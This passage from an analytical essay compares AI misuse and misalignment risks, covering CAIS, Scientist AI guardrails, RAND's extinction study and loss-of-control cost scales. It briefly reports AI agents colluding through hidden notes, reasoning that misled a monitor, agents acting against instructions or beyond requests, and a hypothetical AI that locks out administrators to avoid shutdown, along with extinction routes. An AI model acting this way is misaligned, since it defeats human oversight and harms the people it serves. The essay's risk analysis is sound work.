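So the campaign is a case of misuse, and it bears on misalignment mainly as evidence about capability. In the misuse formula, an agent that replaces ten people affects the number of attempts more clearly than the success rate. It could also increase the number of groups able to try. Measuring uplift as a higher success rate per attempt could therefore miss much of what an agent adds.

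Guru and colleagues gave the campaign the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's scale for AI-enabled attackers. The group behind it used 30 known attack techniques. Dozens of medium-risk attackers used about as many, but this group had an agent link them. The scale can't be used to compare the two kinds of risk, because up to 35 of its points depend on a human attacker's intent, skill and methods, and an agent acting on its own aims would have no human attacker behind it.

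Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that state agencies, criminal groups and lone individuals have since adopted the method. In most of the cyber operations it describes, AI carried out or coordinated the attack, while people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

### Counting the same catastrophe twice

If such an operation caused a catastrophe, one forecaster might classify it by who wanted the harm and another by what carried it out. Let T be a catastrophe that people deliberately cause with AI, and A a catastrophe that an AI agent carries out. An attack in which people direct an agent belongs to both. The probability of at least one of them is

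P(T or A) = P(T) + P(A) − P(T and A)

The last term removes the cases that the first two both include. In this invented example, a catastrophe means at least a million deaths within ten years, and at most one of the three scenarios happens.

| Scenario | Probability | Included in T | Included in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI as a tool | 2% | Yes | No |
| People direct an agent | 3% | Yes | Yes |
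| An agent pursues its own aims | 4% | No | Yes |

Here P(T) is 5% and P(A) is 7%. Adding them gives 12%, but the correct total is 9%, because the 3% for people directing an agent is counted in both. Treating T and A as independent would also give the wrong total, 11.65%, because it would put the overlap at 5% × 7%, or 0.35%. Someone who knew only the 5% and the 7% could conclude only that the total lies between 7% and 12%.

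Forecasters can avoid most of the double counting by limiting A to agents that pursue aims of their own, which makes P(A) 4%. The two estimates still depend on each other, because the same developments can affect both. Suppose capable agents have a 50% chance of becoming cheap. If they do, the probability of misuse is 8% and the probability of misalignment is 7%. If they don't, the probabilities are 2% and 1%. The averages are again 5% and 4%.

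If misuse and misalignment are independent once the price of agents is known, the overall probability of a catastrophe is 8.7%. It rises to 14.4% if agents turn out to be cheap. A forecaster who responded to cheap agents by raising only the misuse estimate would get about 12%, even after subtracting the probability that both occur.

Some changes would lower one of the two probabilities but raise the other. An agent that obeyed every user perfectly might be less likely to pursue aims of its own, but it would also obey users who wanted to cause harm. The spies would not have had to lie to such an agent, as they did to Claude, which Anthropic had trained to avoid harmful behaviour.

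## Proposals to gain the capability without the agent

Customers may prefer agents, as Gwern argues, but developers could still supply much of the same capability in another form. Eric Drexler, a researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes dividing the work among many limited services. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, proposes a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Both proposals mainly address misalignment. A design that prevents misalignment could still help people who want to do damage, or give great power to whoever runs it.

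### Drexler's services

Writing on AI risk usually describes superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as a single mind pursuing a goal. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) traces this picture to an idealised model of human decision-makers. Drexler's alternative, Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), starts from what AI companies do, which is to develop products that perform tasks.

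His argument begins with the automation of research. If AI gradually automates human tasks, it will also automate the tasks of AI research, such as choosing a network design or testing a trained model. Each improvement will then speed up the next. By 2017 researchers were already using automated search to find better network designs and training methods. AI can improve in this way without any system rewriting itself, just as a factory can use its machine tools to make better ones.

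General ability would come from services that develop other services. Suppose a hospital wants a program that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. One service would interpret the request and ask about anything unclear. Others would design, build and test the program, then monitor it in use. The finished program would contain none of the services that built it, so it couldn't redesign itself, and developers could test it thoroughly before release. If these services could do the same for any task, together they would be as general as a single mind.

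Drexler's main example of a safe superhuman service is translation. An ideal translator would know a great deal about psychology, history and chemistry, but it would only take in text and return text, and each job would be short. Training it harder for quality and efficiency would narrow its focus, because any computing power spent on other plans would be wasted. Instrumental convergence would barely apply, because gaining money or ensuring its own survival would not help the system translate a paragraph.

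CAIS includes agents with limited tasks, but Drexler considers a general, self-improving agent with open-ended goals optional. He thinks the incentive to build one would be "remarkably small" because anyone able to do so could more easily build services to do the same work. He also expects services to come first and to include security systems that could contain such an agent if somebody built one.

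### Can separate services compete?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, but weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo's example is writing his own essay, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote, and draw on wide background knowledge. It is hard to see how a service for understanding ideas could pass all of this to a separate service for writing essays. Ngo accepts that a general AI could have parts, but he doubts that parts with jobs chosen by humans can compete with parts shaped freely by training. Even in 2019, *end-to-end* training, in which one system learns the whole path from input to output, was beating other approaches on fairly simple tasks. If many services need the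 same abilities, merging the services would also be more efficient.

Something also has to combine the services. A service that could do this for any task would need superhuman planning and a broad understanding of the world, and might have to manage complex plans for long periods. Its job would be nothing like a translator's. If it had a goal, it could use all the other services to pursue it. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide this coordinator into limited services too, which again raises the question of whether the divided version could compete.

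Companies might also remove the people. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep a chief executive. The combined system might then receive an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

Language models have since provided evidence for Ngo's view of how capability develops. A single model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, jobs that Drexler had expected specialised systems to do. In 2023 he accepted that this weakened his case against unified systems and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He thought such agents would probably be developed, but still saw no persuasive argument that they would be more valuable or safer. He also pointed out that companies adapt general models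 to particular tasks with further training and instructions, so a general model can still provide a limited service.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case for CAIS. Each of OpenAI's agents had a limited task, yet hundreds of them cooperated in an attack that went beyond those tasks. Drexler had argued that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. His safeguards include using different, competing systems and denying them memory of earlier dealings. OpenAI's agents were mostly copies of one model, and they had found a place to leave each other notes, so the incident wasn't a fair test of his design. But it is evidence that limiting each task is not enough if the systems can communicate freely.

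Ngo expected AI services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AI. He thought a superintelligence made of services would be less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent, but he still wanted technical researchers to concentrate on agents, because slightly reducing a large risk can do more good than nearly eliminating a small one. For example, reducing a 50% risk by a tenth removes five percentage points, while reducing a 5% risk by nine tenths removes four and a half.

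### Who would use the services?

Drexler acknowledges that CAIS could empower "bad actors", make dangerous agents easier to develop, and lead to disruptive or addictive products. In his *Book Review* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander says Drexler worries more about misuse by criminals and hostile militaries than about faults in the services themselves. But Alexander notes that Drexler spends little of the report on misuse. Drexler seems to hope that existing institutions, or well-meaning people with services of their own, will deal with it.

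That hope depends on defence keeping up with attack, which is easier in software than in biology. CAIS could also make misuse worse, because it includes services for building new services. A translation program is little help to someone planning an epidemic, but a general development service might build whatever that person needed. Drexler suggests guiding services with models that predict human approval. These models could reject an openly harmful request, but they would also have to recognise a harmful project divided into innocent-looking tasks, the method the spies used to get past Claude's safeguards in 2025. Someone could even buy several harmless services and connect them to make an agent.

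Restricting access would reduce these dangers, but it would leave the most powerful services with a few companies and governments. Alexander imagines strategy services that run presidential campaigns and advise governments. He also describes AI researcher Paul Christiano's worry that AI will be better at tasks with measurable results, such as increasing clicks or profits, than at vaguer ones, such as giving people something of real value. This would favour organisations that already pursue clicks and profits. By 2023 Drexler expected the main threat to come from irresponsible, malicious or power-seeking people.

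### How Scientist AI would work

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a single system meant to have broad knowledge but no goals. They see dangers in both of the main ways of training language models. A model that learns to imitate human writing may also imitate human drives such as self-preservation. A model that learns from rewards may seek the reward in ways its developers didn't intend, including deception. Scientist AI would instead learn to explain its data.

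It has two parts. The *world model* generates theories about what causes what, and gives each theory a weight according to how well it explains the data and how simple it is:

weight of a theory ∝ prior × likelihood

The *likelihood* is the probability of observing the data if the theory is true. The *prior* is higher for simpler theories, halving with every extra bit needed to write the theory down. A theory that is 10 bits longer than its rival therefore receives the same weight only if it makes the data 1,024 times more likely.

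The *inference machine* then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions according to their weights. Suppose two theories describe how a new drug works. One has a weight of 80% and predicts a 1% chance of serious harm, while the other has a weight of 20% and predicts a 60% chance. The weighted average is 12.8%. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report 1%, which could be a disastrous underestimate. No computer can consider every possible theory, so in practice a neural network would learn to approximate this average.

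Much human writing is false or biased, so Scientist AI would treat written statements as evidence of what people say. If a company states on its website that a drug is safe, the system would record that the company made this statement. It would treat the drug's actual safety as a separate, unobserved fact to estimate. The company might have made the statement because the drug is safe, but it might also have made it to sell the drug. Bengio and colleagues hope the system can learn about human goals and lies in this way without adopting them.

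Scientist AI could also contribute to research without carrying out experiments. It would propose competing theories and find an experiment likely to distinguish between them. Scientists would perform the experiment and add the result to the data.

### What makes a system an agent?

Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances* (ways to act on the world). A person with complete locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. A system is goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A program trained only to estimate the probability that a photograph shows a cat has no such preference, but it would gain one if its developers artificially gave cats twice as much weight.

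Scientist AI is meant to have intelligence but no goals, and its only action would be to give probabilities. It would also keep no memory between questions, so it could not carry a plan from one to the next. Bengio and colleagues think that removing intelligence, goals or the ability to act would be enough to prevent most kinds of loss of control, but they restrict both goals and actions as a precaution.

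But even a probability can affect the event it predicts. If a trusted system predicts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure, while if it predicts that the bank will survive, they may leave their money there and the bank may survive. Either prediction would then be accurate, so a system with a hidden preference could choose between them without making a mistake. Yudkowsky's example of the patient whose death makes a prediction come true illustrates the same problem.

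The proposed solution is to ask the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer. This question has only one correct answer, but the answer describes a world slightly different from the one in which people read it. A system rewarded for accuracy over many years would be more worrying, because it could earn more reward by making the world more predictable. Scientist AI would therefore learn from a fixed dataset, and its training would never reward it for the effects of its answers. The o3 experiments are a reason to take this precaution seriously, since training on rewards seems to have given that model goals that involve its grader.

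### Using Scientist AI as a guardrail

Since companies may build powerful agents anyway, Bengio and colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a *guardrail*, a system that checks an agent's actions before they take effect. Suppose an agent at an online shop has instructions not to harm customers and wants to delete old records. The guardrail would consider the plausible meanings of "harm", which might include losing the proof of purchase for a product still under guarantee. It would estimate the probability that the deletion would cause harm in at least one of these senses, and block the deletion if that probability was above a chosen threshold.

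A guardrail of this kind might have helped in one of Anthropic's incidents, in which Mythos 5's written reasoning misled an AI monitor into treating the internet as simulated. Scientist AI would record only that the model had written that the internet was simulated, and would estimate separately whether this was true. That advantage follows from the design, but an experiment would have to confirm it.

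The guardrail would need to be at least as capable as the agent it checked, or the agent might find ways around it. A company would have to run two very capable systems and wait for one to approve the other's actions. Competition would give companies a reason to weaken these checks or leave them out. As a short-term measure, Bengio and colleagues propose adapting an existing language model, but such a model has learned by imitating people, which the full design is meant to avoid.

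### LawZero's safety case

Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit launched in Montréal in June 2025 to develop the idea. In July 2026 LawZero released *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), which gives a mathematical argument for the design's safety. "Disinterested" means the system has no stake in the effects of its predictions.

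The central theorem concerns the chance that training will produce a dangerous predictor. A predictor is dangerous if its answers would raise the odds of some specified harm by more than a set amount, even with a guardrail in place. In simplified notation, the result is

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To find R, the researchers imagine sorting untrained, randomly generated predictors into groups with similar training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If C is a billion, the upper limit is 100%, which is uninformative.

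To show why R should be small, the paper describes a predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 users might require the predictor to approve 100 bad replies to each, for a total of 10,000 mistakes in the same direction. If each mistake had a 1% chance and all were independent, the probability of making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the researchers offer this figure only as an illustration.

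But a neural network's mistakes often have a common cause. A single tendency to underestimate slow psychological harm could produce thousands of these mistakes, much as one incompetent government can make several safeguards fail. The researchers reply that training doesn't reward the predictor for causing harm, so training could concentrate on dangerous predictors only by accident. They acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice. Experiments could show that a proposed value of R is too low, but they couldn't prove on their own that the value is right.

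Small risks can also add up. The guardrail in the 2026 paper compares the odds of harm if the system gives an answer with the odds if it withholds the answer. If the guardrail allowed increases of up to 1% and the increases multiplied, a thousand answers at that limit would raise the odds about 21,000 times, turning a one-in-a-million chance of harm into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore assume separately that the whole series of answers is safe, and developers would have to check that assumption for each use.

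The theorem covers only dangers that an ideal reasoner could predict from the training data. It doesn't cover honest mistakes, interactions between several predictors, or agents built on top of a predictor. The paper sets requirements for separating claims from facts but doesn't supply a finished method. It proposes experiments to test its assumptions and reports no results from a fully trained Scientist AI.

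The next stage is to build the system at scale, and in late July 2026 LawZero announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating its core components. The press release for LawZero's safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), also describes agentic extensions as a current research direction. The theorem doesn't cover these extensions, so even if it holds for the predictor, LawZero would need a separate safety argument for any agent it builds.

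### Accurate answers can still do harm

LawZero claims that the design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This could be true of misalignment, because a predictor that deceived people would also be less accurate, but it isn't true of misuse. An accurate explanation of why a virus won't grow in the laboratory would help both a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack, and better answers could help both of them more.

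Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025, giving biological weapons, explosives and political propaganda as examples of what users might seek help with. They also described how someone could turn the system into an agent with a simple program, much like Tallinn's, that repeatedly queries the system about what to do next and carries out the answers.

Their technical defence is to have another copy of Scientist AI decide whether each answer is safe to release. That could stop an ordinary customer, but anyone who controlled the system or stole a copy could remove the check. They accept that technical measures won't be enough and also call for laws and international treaties.

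Somebody also has to decide which harms the guardrail should prevent. One possible choice in the 2026 paper is an excessive concentration of money, computing power or political influence in one actor. A guardrail could therefore help prevent a seizure of power, but the people who configure it could omit that harm if they wanted power for themselves.

A design that reduces misalignment may not reduce the total risk. In the earlier invented example, misuse at 5% and misalignment at 4% gave a total of 9%. If a new design cut misalignment to 1% but raised misuse to 8% because it was more useful to attackers, the total would still be 9%. The table compares the likely effects of CAIS and Scientist AI on each kind of risk, assuming that developers build them as proposed.

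| Risk | CAIS | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse** | **Removes:** little, although services can refuse harmful requests.<br>**Leaves:** harmful projects divided into innocent-looking tasks.<br>**Adds:** services that can build new harmful tools. | **Removes:** some misuse, while the guardrail is in place.<br>**Leaves:** operators and thieves who can switch the guardrail off.<br>**Adds:** more accurate scientific help for attackers. |
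| **Misalignment** | **Removes:** the need for one agent with open-ended goals.<br>**Leaves:** the chance that someone builds such an agent anyway.<br>**Adds:** a coordinating service that could itself become an agent. | **Removes:** rewards for influencing the world, and so a main source of hidden goals.<br>**Leaves:** hidden goals that arise by accident.<br>**Adds:** a predictor that others can turn into an agent. |
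| **Accident** | **Removes:** some faults, through testing of stable, limited products.<br>**Leaves:** ordinary bugs.<br>**Adds:** failures caused by interactions between services. | **Removes:** some overconfident mistakes, by averaging over theories.<br>**Leaves:** hazards that the data don't reveal.<br>**Adds:** reliance on one system's estimates of harm. |
| **Concentration of power** | **Removes:** the need for a single system that controls everything.<br>**Leaves:** control by whoever owns the best services.<br>**Adds:** superhuman strategic advice for those owners. | **Removes:** some attempts to seize power, if the guardrail covers them.<br>**Leaves:** control by whoever runs the system.<br>**Adds:** power for whoever decides what counts as harm. |

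## How bad the worst outcomes could be

People who compare the two risks often conclude that misuse is more likely but can do only limited damage, while a hostile agent is less likely but could permanently end human control. Each conclusion combines a claim about probability with a separate claim about severity. A pandemic that kills ten million people is equally severe whether it had a 1% or a 20% chance of happening.

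### What makes one catastrophe worse than another

The number of deaths is the obvious measure of severity. The MIT survey also ranks outcomes by the amount of harm, on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Chin counts a risk as catastrophic if it could kill several million people, or if it could severely disrupt the world's social and political order, regardless of how many people it kills.

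Some disasters are much easier to recover from than others. The Black Death killed between 30% and 60% of Europe's people, but the population eventually recovered. A permanent seizure of power would be worse in this respect, even if it killed no one.

How bad an outcome gets also depends on whether its cause adapts to attempts to stop it. Carlsmith compares power-seeking AI with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A virus is in between, since it can evolve to evade a vaccine but can't plan. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, discuss a scenario from Bengio and colleagues in which an AI secretly prepares and releases a lethal virus. People would need months or years to test and manufacture a vaccine, and the AI could use that time to release more viruses. Human attackers could do the same, but only until someone caught them.

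A disaster is also worse if many systems fail together, because recovery usually depends on help from places that are still working. In another scenario that Stix and colleagues discuss, companies and agencies across the United States adopt an AI security system, which begins to treat attempts to shut it down as threats. It locks administrators out, and work at hospitals and ports slows drastically. The researchers' upper estimate of the cost is $25.4 trillion, or 87% of yearly US economic output. They based it on Hurricane Maria, which did damage worth the same share of Puerto Rico's output in 2017. Even this estimate could be too low, because Puerto Rico received supplies and repair crews from the mainland, and in this scenario the mainland would be disrupted too.

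Chin calls a risk *linear* if the harm follows directly from the cause and *non-linear* if small failures cause further ones, as when a minor delay brings down a tightly scheduled supply chain. Attacks with biological or nuclear weapons are linear in this sense. That partly supports the idea that the harm from misuse is limited, since the attack ends unless the attackers strike again.

### Could an AI kill everyone?

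In 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could cause human extinction, the most extreme outcome. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then looked for one that would disprove this. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try to, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

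An AI might cause a nuclear war if a government gave it a part in launch decisions, if it deceived leaders with false messages or sensor data, or if it broke into the control systems. But even if it launched all the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would probably survive. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

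Engineered pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. Leaving only 4,000 alive would require killing 99.99995%. The team decided that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone infected, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them. The AI would also need human helpers or capable robots to make and spread the pathogens, and it would have to keep running after the people who maintained its power supply and data centres had died. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as saying that it could not tell whether this was a likely extinction risk but "cannot rule out the possibility".

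Robots could make that route easier. A separate RAND paper raises the possibility that, in the future, a single software update could make millions of robots serve an AI-enabled adversary. In one of RAND's planning scenarios, an AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies at the same time.

The third route was geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, perhaps near the poles. But industry can already make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat that might refute its own hypothesis, although it was unclear what an AI would contribute.

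Vermeer lists four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of doing so
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people

He thinks an AI that lacked any one of these four would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He also thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to. The objective needn't be the AI's final goal, since an AI that only wanted to make paperclips might kill people to avoid being switched off.

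The study is good evidence that sudden extinction is harder to cause than many people assume. It is weaker evidence about the total risk of extinction, because it covers three known methods and a very capable AI might find others. The methods could also be combined. The Sociable reports that the team noted a pathogen would not have to be so lethal if nuclear strikes then hit the surviving towns, and that a small surviving population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

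The study is even weaker evidence about whether an AI could end human control, since conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In May 1940 German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of about nine million, surrendered almost at once. An AI that gained control in a similar way could take as long as it liked over whatever it did next. A hostile agent therefore wouldn't need to be able to exterminate humanity quickly to end human control.

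### Can a tool do as much damage?

The other half of the common view, that the harm from misuse is limited, faces a serious objection. The dangerous systems Carlsmith describes combine great ability with planning and strategic awareness, but a person misusing an AI can supply the planning and awareness. The AI then needs only the ability, so a catastrophe from misuse could also come sooner.

Suppose an intelligence agency has an AI system that is far better than any human at hacking, persuasion and analysis but has no aims. The agency's officers choose the targets and decide when to act, when to hide and how to respond to countermeasures. Over several years they break into other governments' systems, distort the news that foreign voters see, and make rival countries dependent on services that only the agency can provide. If they succeed, nearly everyone else permanently loses any say over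 the future. This would be an existential catastrophe in much the same way as an AI takeover, even though humans would be in charge. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, was a small example of the same division of labour, in which people spent years planning and the program had no aims.

RAND's findings on geoengineering support the objection. According to The Sociable, the minimum requirements for causing extinction through geoengineering are large-scale chemical manufacturing, concealment and the intention to do it. They don't include the ability to operate without people, presumably because the gases would keep heating the planet on their own. A government with a large chemical industry might meet all three requirements with AI as a tool, or with no AI. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that "we humans don't need AI's help to destroy ourselves".

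New weapons could also increase the maximum damage from misuse. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, considers weapons technology the biggest threat from AI misuse because the harm could be severe and there are clear ways it could happen on a large scale. It expects biological weapons and cyberattacks to be the main dangers in the near term, followed by autonomous drones and faster weapons research, and later by advanced nuclear arms and weapons built at the molecular scale.

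Still, human attackers have limits that an agent might not have. Very few people want a result that would kill them too, so the geoengineering route would appeal to almost no government. More people want to rule the world, but they can supervise only so much at once, and they quarrel, change sides and die. Their messages and purchases leave traces that other governments can find. Above all, if their tool only gives advice, they need accomplices, who may refuse.

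A regime could escape that dependence by having machines do the work, but then it would be using agents. A catastrophe that ends most people's control over the future therefore doesn't require an AI with goals of its own, but making that loss permanent probably does require AI that acts, even if people give the orders. One could reasonably describe the agency and its system together as a single agent with all of Carlsmith's properties. However, police can arrest the officers and a company can cut off their access, and neither measure would help much against an AI that had already escaped its owners.

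### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

The discussion so far has assumed that a person or an AI is trying to cause the disaster. Kasirzadeh describes a gradual build-up of smaller disruptions in which nobody plans the damage as a whole. She calls the usual picture the *decisive* hypothesis, in which superintelligent AI causes an abrupt, large-scale event that humanity can't recover from. The paperclip-making AI is an example. Each computer it takes over makes it better at taking over others, and nothing in its surroundings limits it the way scarce prey limits the number of predators.

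Kasirzadeh illustrates the gradual path, her *accumulative* hypothesis, with a scenario set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate nearly impossible. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals can break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Life is much worse, but civilisation still functions.

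In one scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off the electricity on three continents when financial markets are already unstable and people no longer believe officials or the news. Markets collapse, people riot when they need to cooperate, and governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Without the existing instability and distrust, the same attack might have caused only a few terrible weeks.

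The two paths differ in their causes as well as their speed. On the decisive path, a single system with influence over nearly everything causes the catastrophe. On the accumulative path, many systems cause it together. None of them is superintelligent, but each affects a particular part of society and makes the others' effects worse. Some are tools, some are agents, and people misuse only some of them, so the catastrophe as a whole would be neither misuse nor misalignment.

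Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. That explains why a collapse could be global, but not why it would be permanent. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could revive the species. This scenario would probably leave many more. They might never rebuild what they had lost, or a later disaster might kill them, but the argument is incomplete without a reason to expect either. As it stands, the accumulative path is more convincing as a route to a global catastrophe than to an existential one.

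Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting effects. Kasirzadeh takes this as a reason to monitor them and simulate how they interact, which remains to be done. If she is right about the interactions, calling a single attack "limited" can mislead, because its damage depends on the condition of the society it hits.

### A scale for loss of control

Stix and colleagues tried to compare how bad such outcomes could be on a common scale. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but only 12 were specific enough to estimate an economic cost. They plotted these 12 by *severity*, which is how many people the event affects and how badly, and *persistence*, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They also divided loss of control into three degrees.

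A *deviation* causes some harm but is easy to contain. One AI system wiped a company's production database after users had told it not to change anything. OpenAI's agent Operator bought eggs for a journalist who had only asked it to find the cheapest ones. The break-in at Hugging Face probably also counts as a deviation, since the company locked the agents out within two days. Researchers at RAND expect AI misbehaviour, from minor mistakes to physical damage, to become a normal risk for businesses and governments.

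*Bounded* loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is possible but difficult and perhaps very expensive. To count as bounded, a loss of control must cost at least about $1.4 billion, the US government's 2011 threshold for a cyberattack of national importance, adjusted for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded. The other four are *strict* loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as possible, and all four end in human extinction.

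The researchers convert each cost into a score with the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

so every tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The threshold of $1.4 billion scores 62. In the mildest of the social scenarios, an AI email assistant gradually makes people more anxious and distrustful. The researchers assume that one more American adult in a hundred develops an anxiety disorder, which costs $6.3 billion a year in medical care and scores 66. Extinction costs about 86,000 times as much and scores 100. A reader who took the scores at face value would badly underestimate the difference.

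The table places a tool scenario and an agent scenario on these scales. Stix and colleagues described an AI that manipulates terrorists into making biological weapons, and estimated the cost of the result as that of a pandemic as large as COVID-19. The tool scenario uses the same cost but assumes that the terrorists had the idea themselves and used AI only for advice. The agent scenario comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story by Kokotajlo and colleagues.

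| | Tool scenario | Agent scenario |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Terrorists make and release a virus with an AI's advice | An AI releases a dozen pathogens, then hunts down survivors with drones |
| Estimated cost | $14.4 trillion | $543.5 trillion |
| Severity score | 89 | 100 |
| Persistence score | 89 | 100 |
| Degree, if applied to both | Bounded | Strict |
| Does the cause adapt? | Only while the attackers are free | Yes, until nobody is left |

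The two persistence scores are copies of the severity scores. The researchers had no separate data on persistence, so they used the same cost for both, reasoning that harm that is harder to stop usually lasts longer and costs more. This hides the main difference between a tool and an agent, because they define persistence as depending partly on how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more harm. In the original story, the AI has copied itself to data centres around the world and could help other terrorists. In the tool version, nobody has to stop the AI, so persistence should be lower even if the pandemic costs just as much. Persistence also differs from irreversibility, since it measures how hard the harm is to stop, not how hard it is to repair.

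The researchers estimated the costs by different methods. For extinction, they averaged the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, with an older estimate of $600 trillion that values each life at $50,000. For the smaller pandemic, they used estimates of the economic damage from COVID-19. At $50,000 a life, a cost of $14.4 trillion would equal 288 million deaths, far more than COVID-19 caused. Neither method includes the value of the generations who would never be born. Stix and colleagues describe their boundaries as inexact and suggest that later work could measure health or wellbeing instead.

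They also leave out human disempowerment because its cost is too uncertain to estimate. They treat Carlsmith's scenario as extinction, although his argument doesn't require anyone to die. If AI systems took permanent control while everyone lived and the economy kept growing, the estimated cost might be zero, and the chart would not show the outcome that worries Carlsmith most.

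## What experts and forecasters estimate

Most surveys about AI risk treat AI as a single danger, so they can't show whether experts worry more about people who misuse AI or about systems with aims of their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts about the two separately in the MIT survey, which they ran with the University of Queensland in late 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the full results.

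They used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November, and 214 of the experts completed all of them. They came from 37 countries, but 79% of those who gave a region were in Europe or North America. About 45% worked at universities, and only nine worked for a leading AI company.

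For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among the five levels of harm, so 15 points on the top level meant a 15% chance of catastrophe by 2030. On the casualty scale, negligible harm meant minor injuries at most, and minor harm meant worse injuries but no deaths. Substantial harm meant up to 99 casualties, severe harm meant up to a million deaths, and catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence. The experts had similar scales for nine other kinds of harm, such as financial loss and damage to infrastructure.

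Saeri and colleagues report the mean of these answers, which a few very high estimates can raise considerably. If eight experts out of ten say 5% and the other two say 80%, the mean is 20%, although most of the group thinks a catastrophe is unlikely. The experts disagreed most about how many points to give the top level, so a typical expert may have given it fewer than the mean.

### Misuse and misalignment side by side

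The category closest to misuse of AI as a tool covers cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. The experts estimated a 21.0% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and organisations continue their existing practices. For AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals or values, they estimated about 17%.

The experts then imagined "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks, and their estimates fell by a little under half, to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and 9% for AI with its own goals. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left these efforts vague, so the experts may have had very different policies in mind.

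The difference between 21% and 17% is small, and the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks (15.1% to 27.5%) includes the estimate for misalignment. Another question gives better evidence that more experts worry about misuse than misalignment. All respondents chose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns, and 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, more than any other risk. AI with its own goals was not among the top five. But people may choose a risk because it seems urgent or familiar, even if they don't consider it the most likely to become a catastrophe.

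A third category, "dangerous capabilities", had the highest estimate, at 21.5%, falling to 12% with precautions. It covers harm from systems that are good at things like deception, designing weapons, hacking or copying themselves, whether the cause is malicious people, misaligned systems or some other failure. It therefore includes risks from both capable tools and human-like agents. One expert justified rating the category as severe by citing AI-guided drones in the war in Ukraine, which would fit equally well under weapons. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helped someone make a biological weapon could also belong in either of these categories. Adding up the three estimates would count many of the same disasters twice, and there is no way to tell how much of the 21.5% is misuse.

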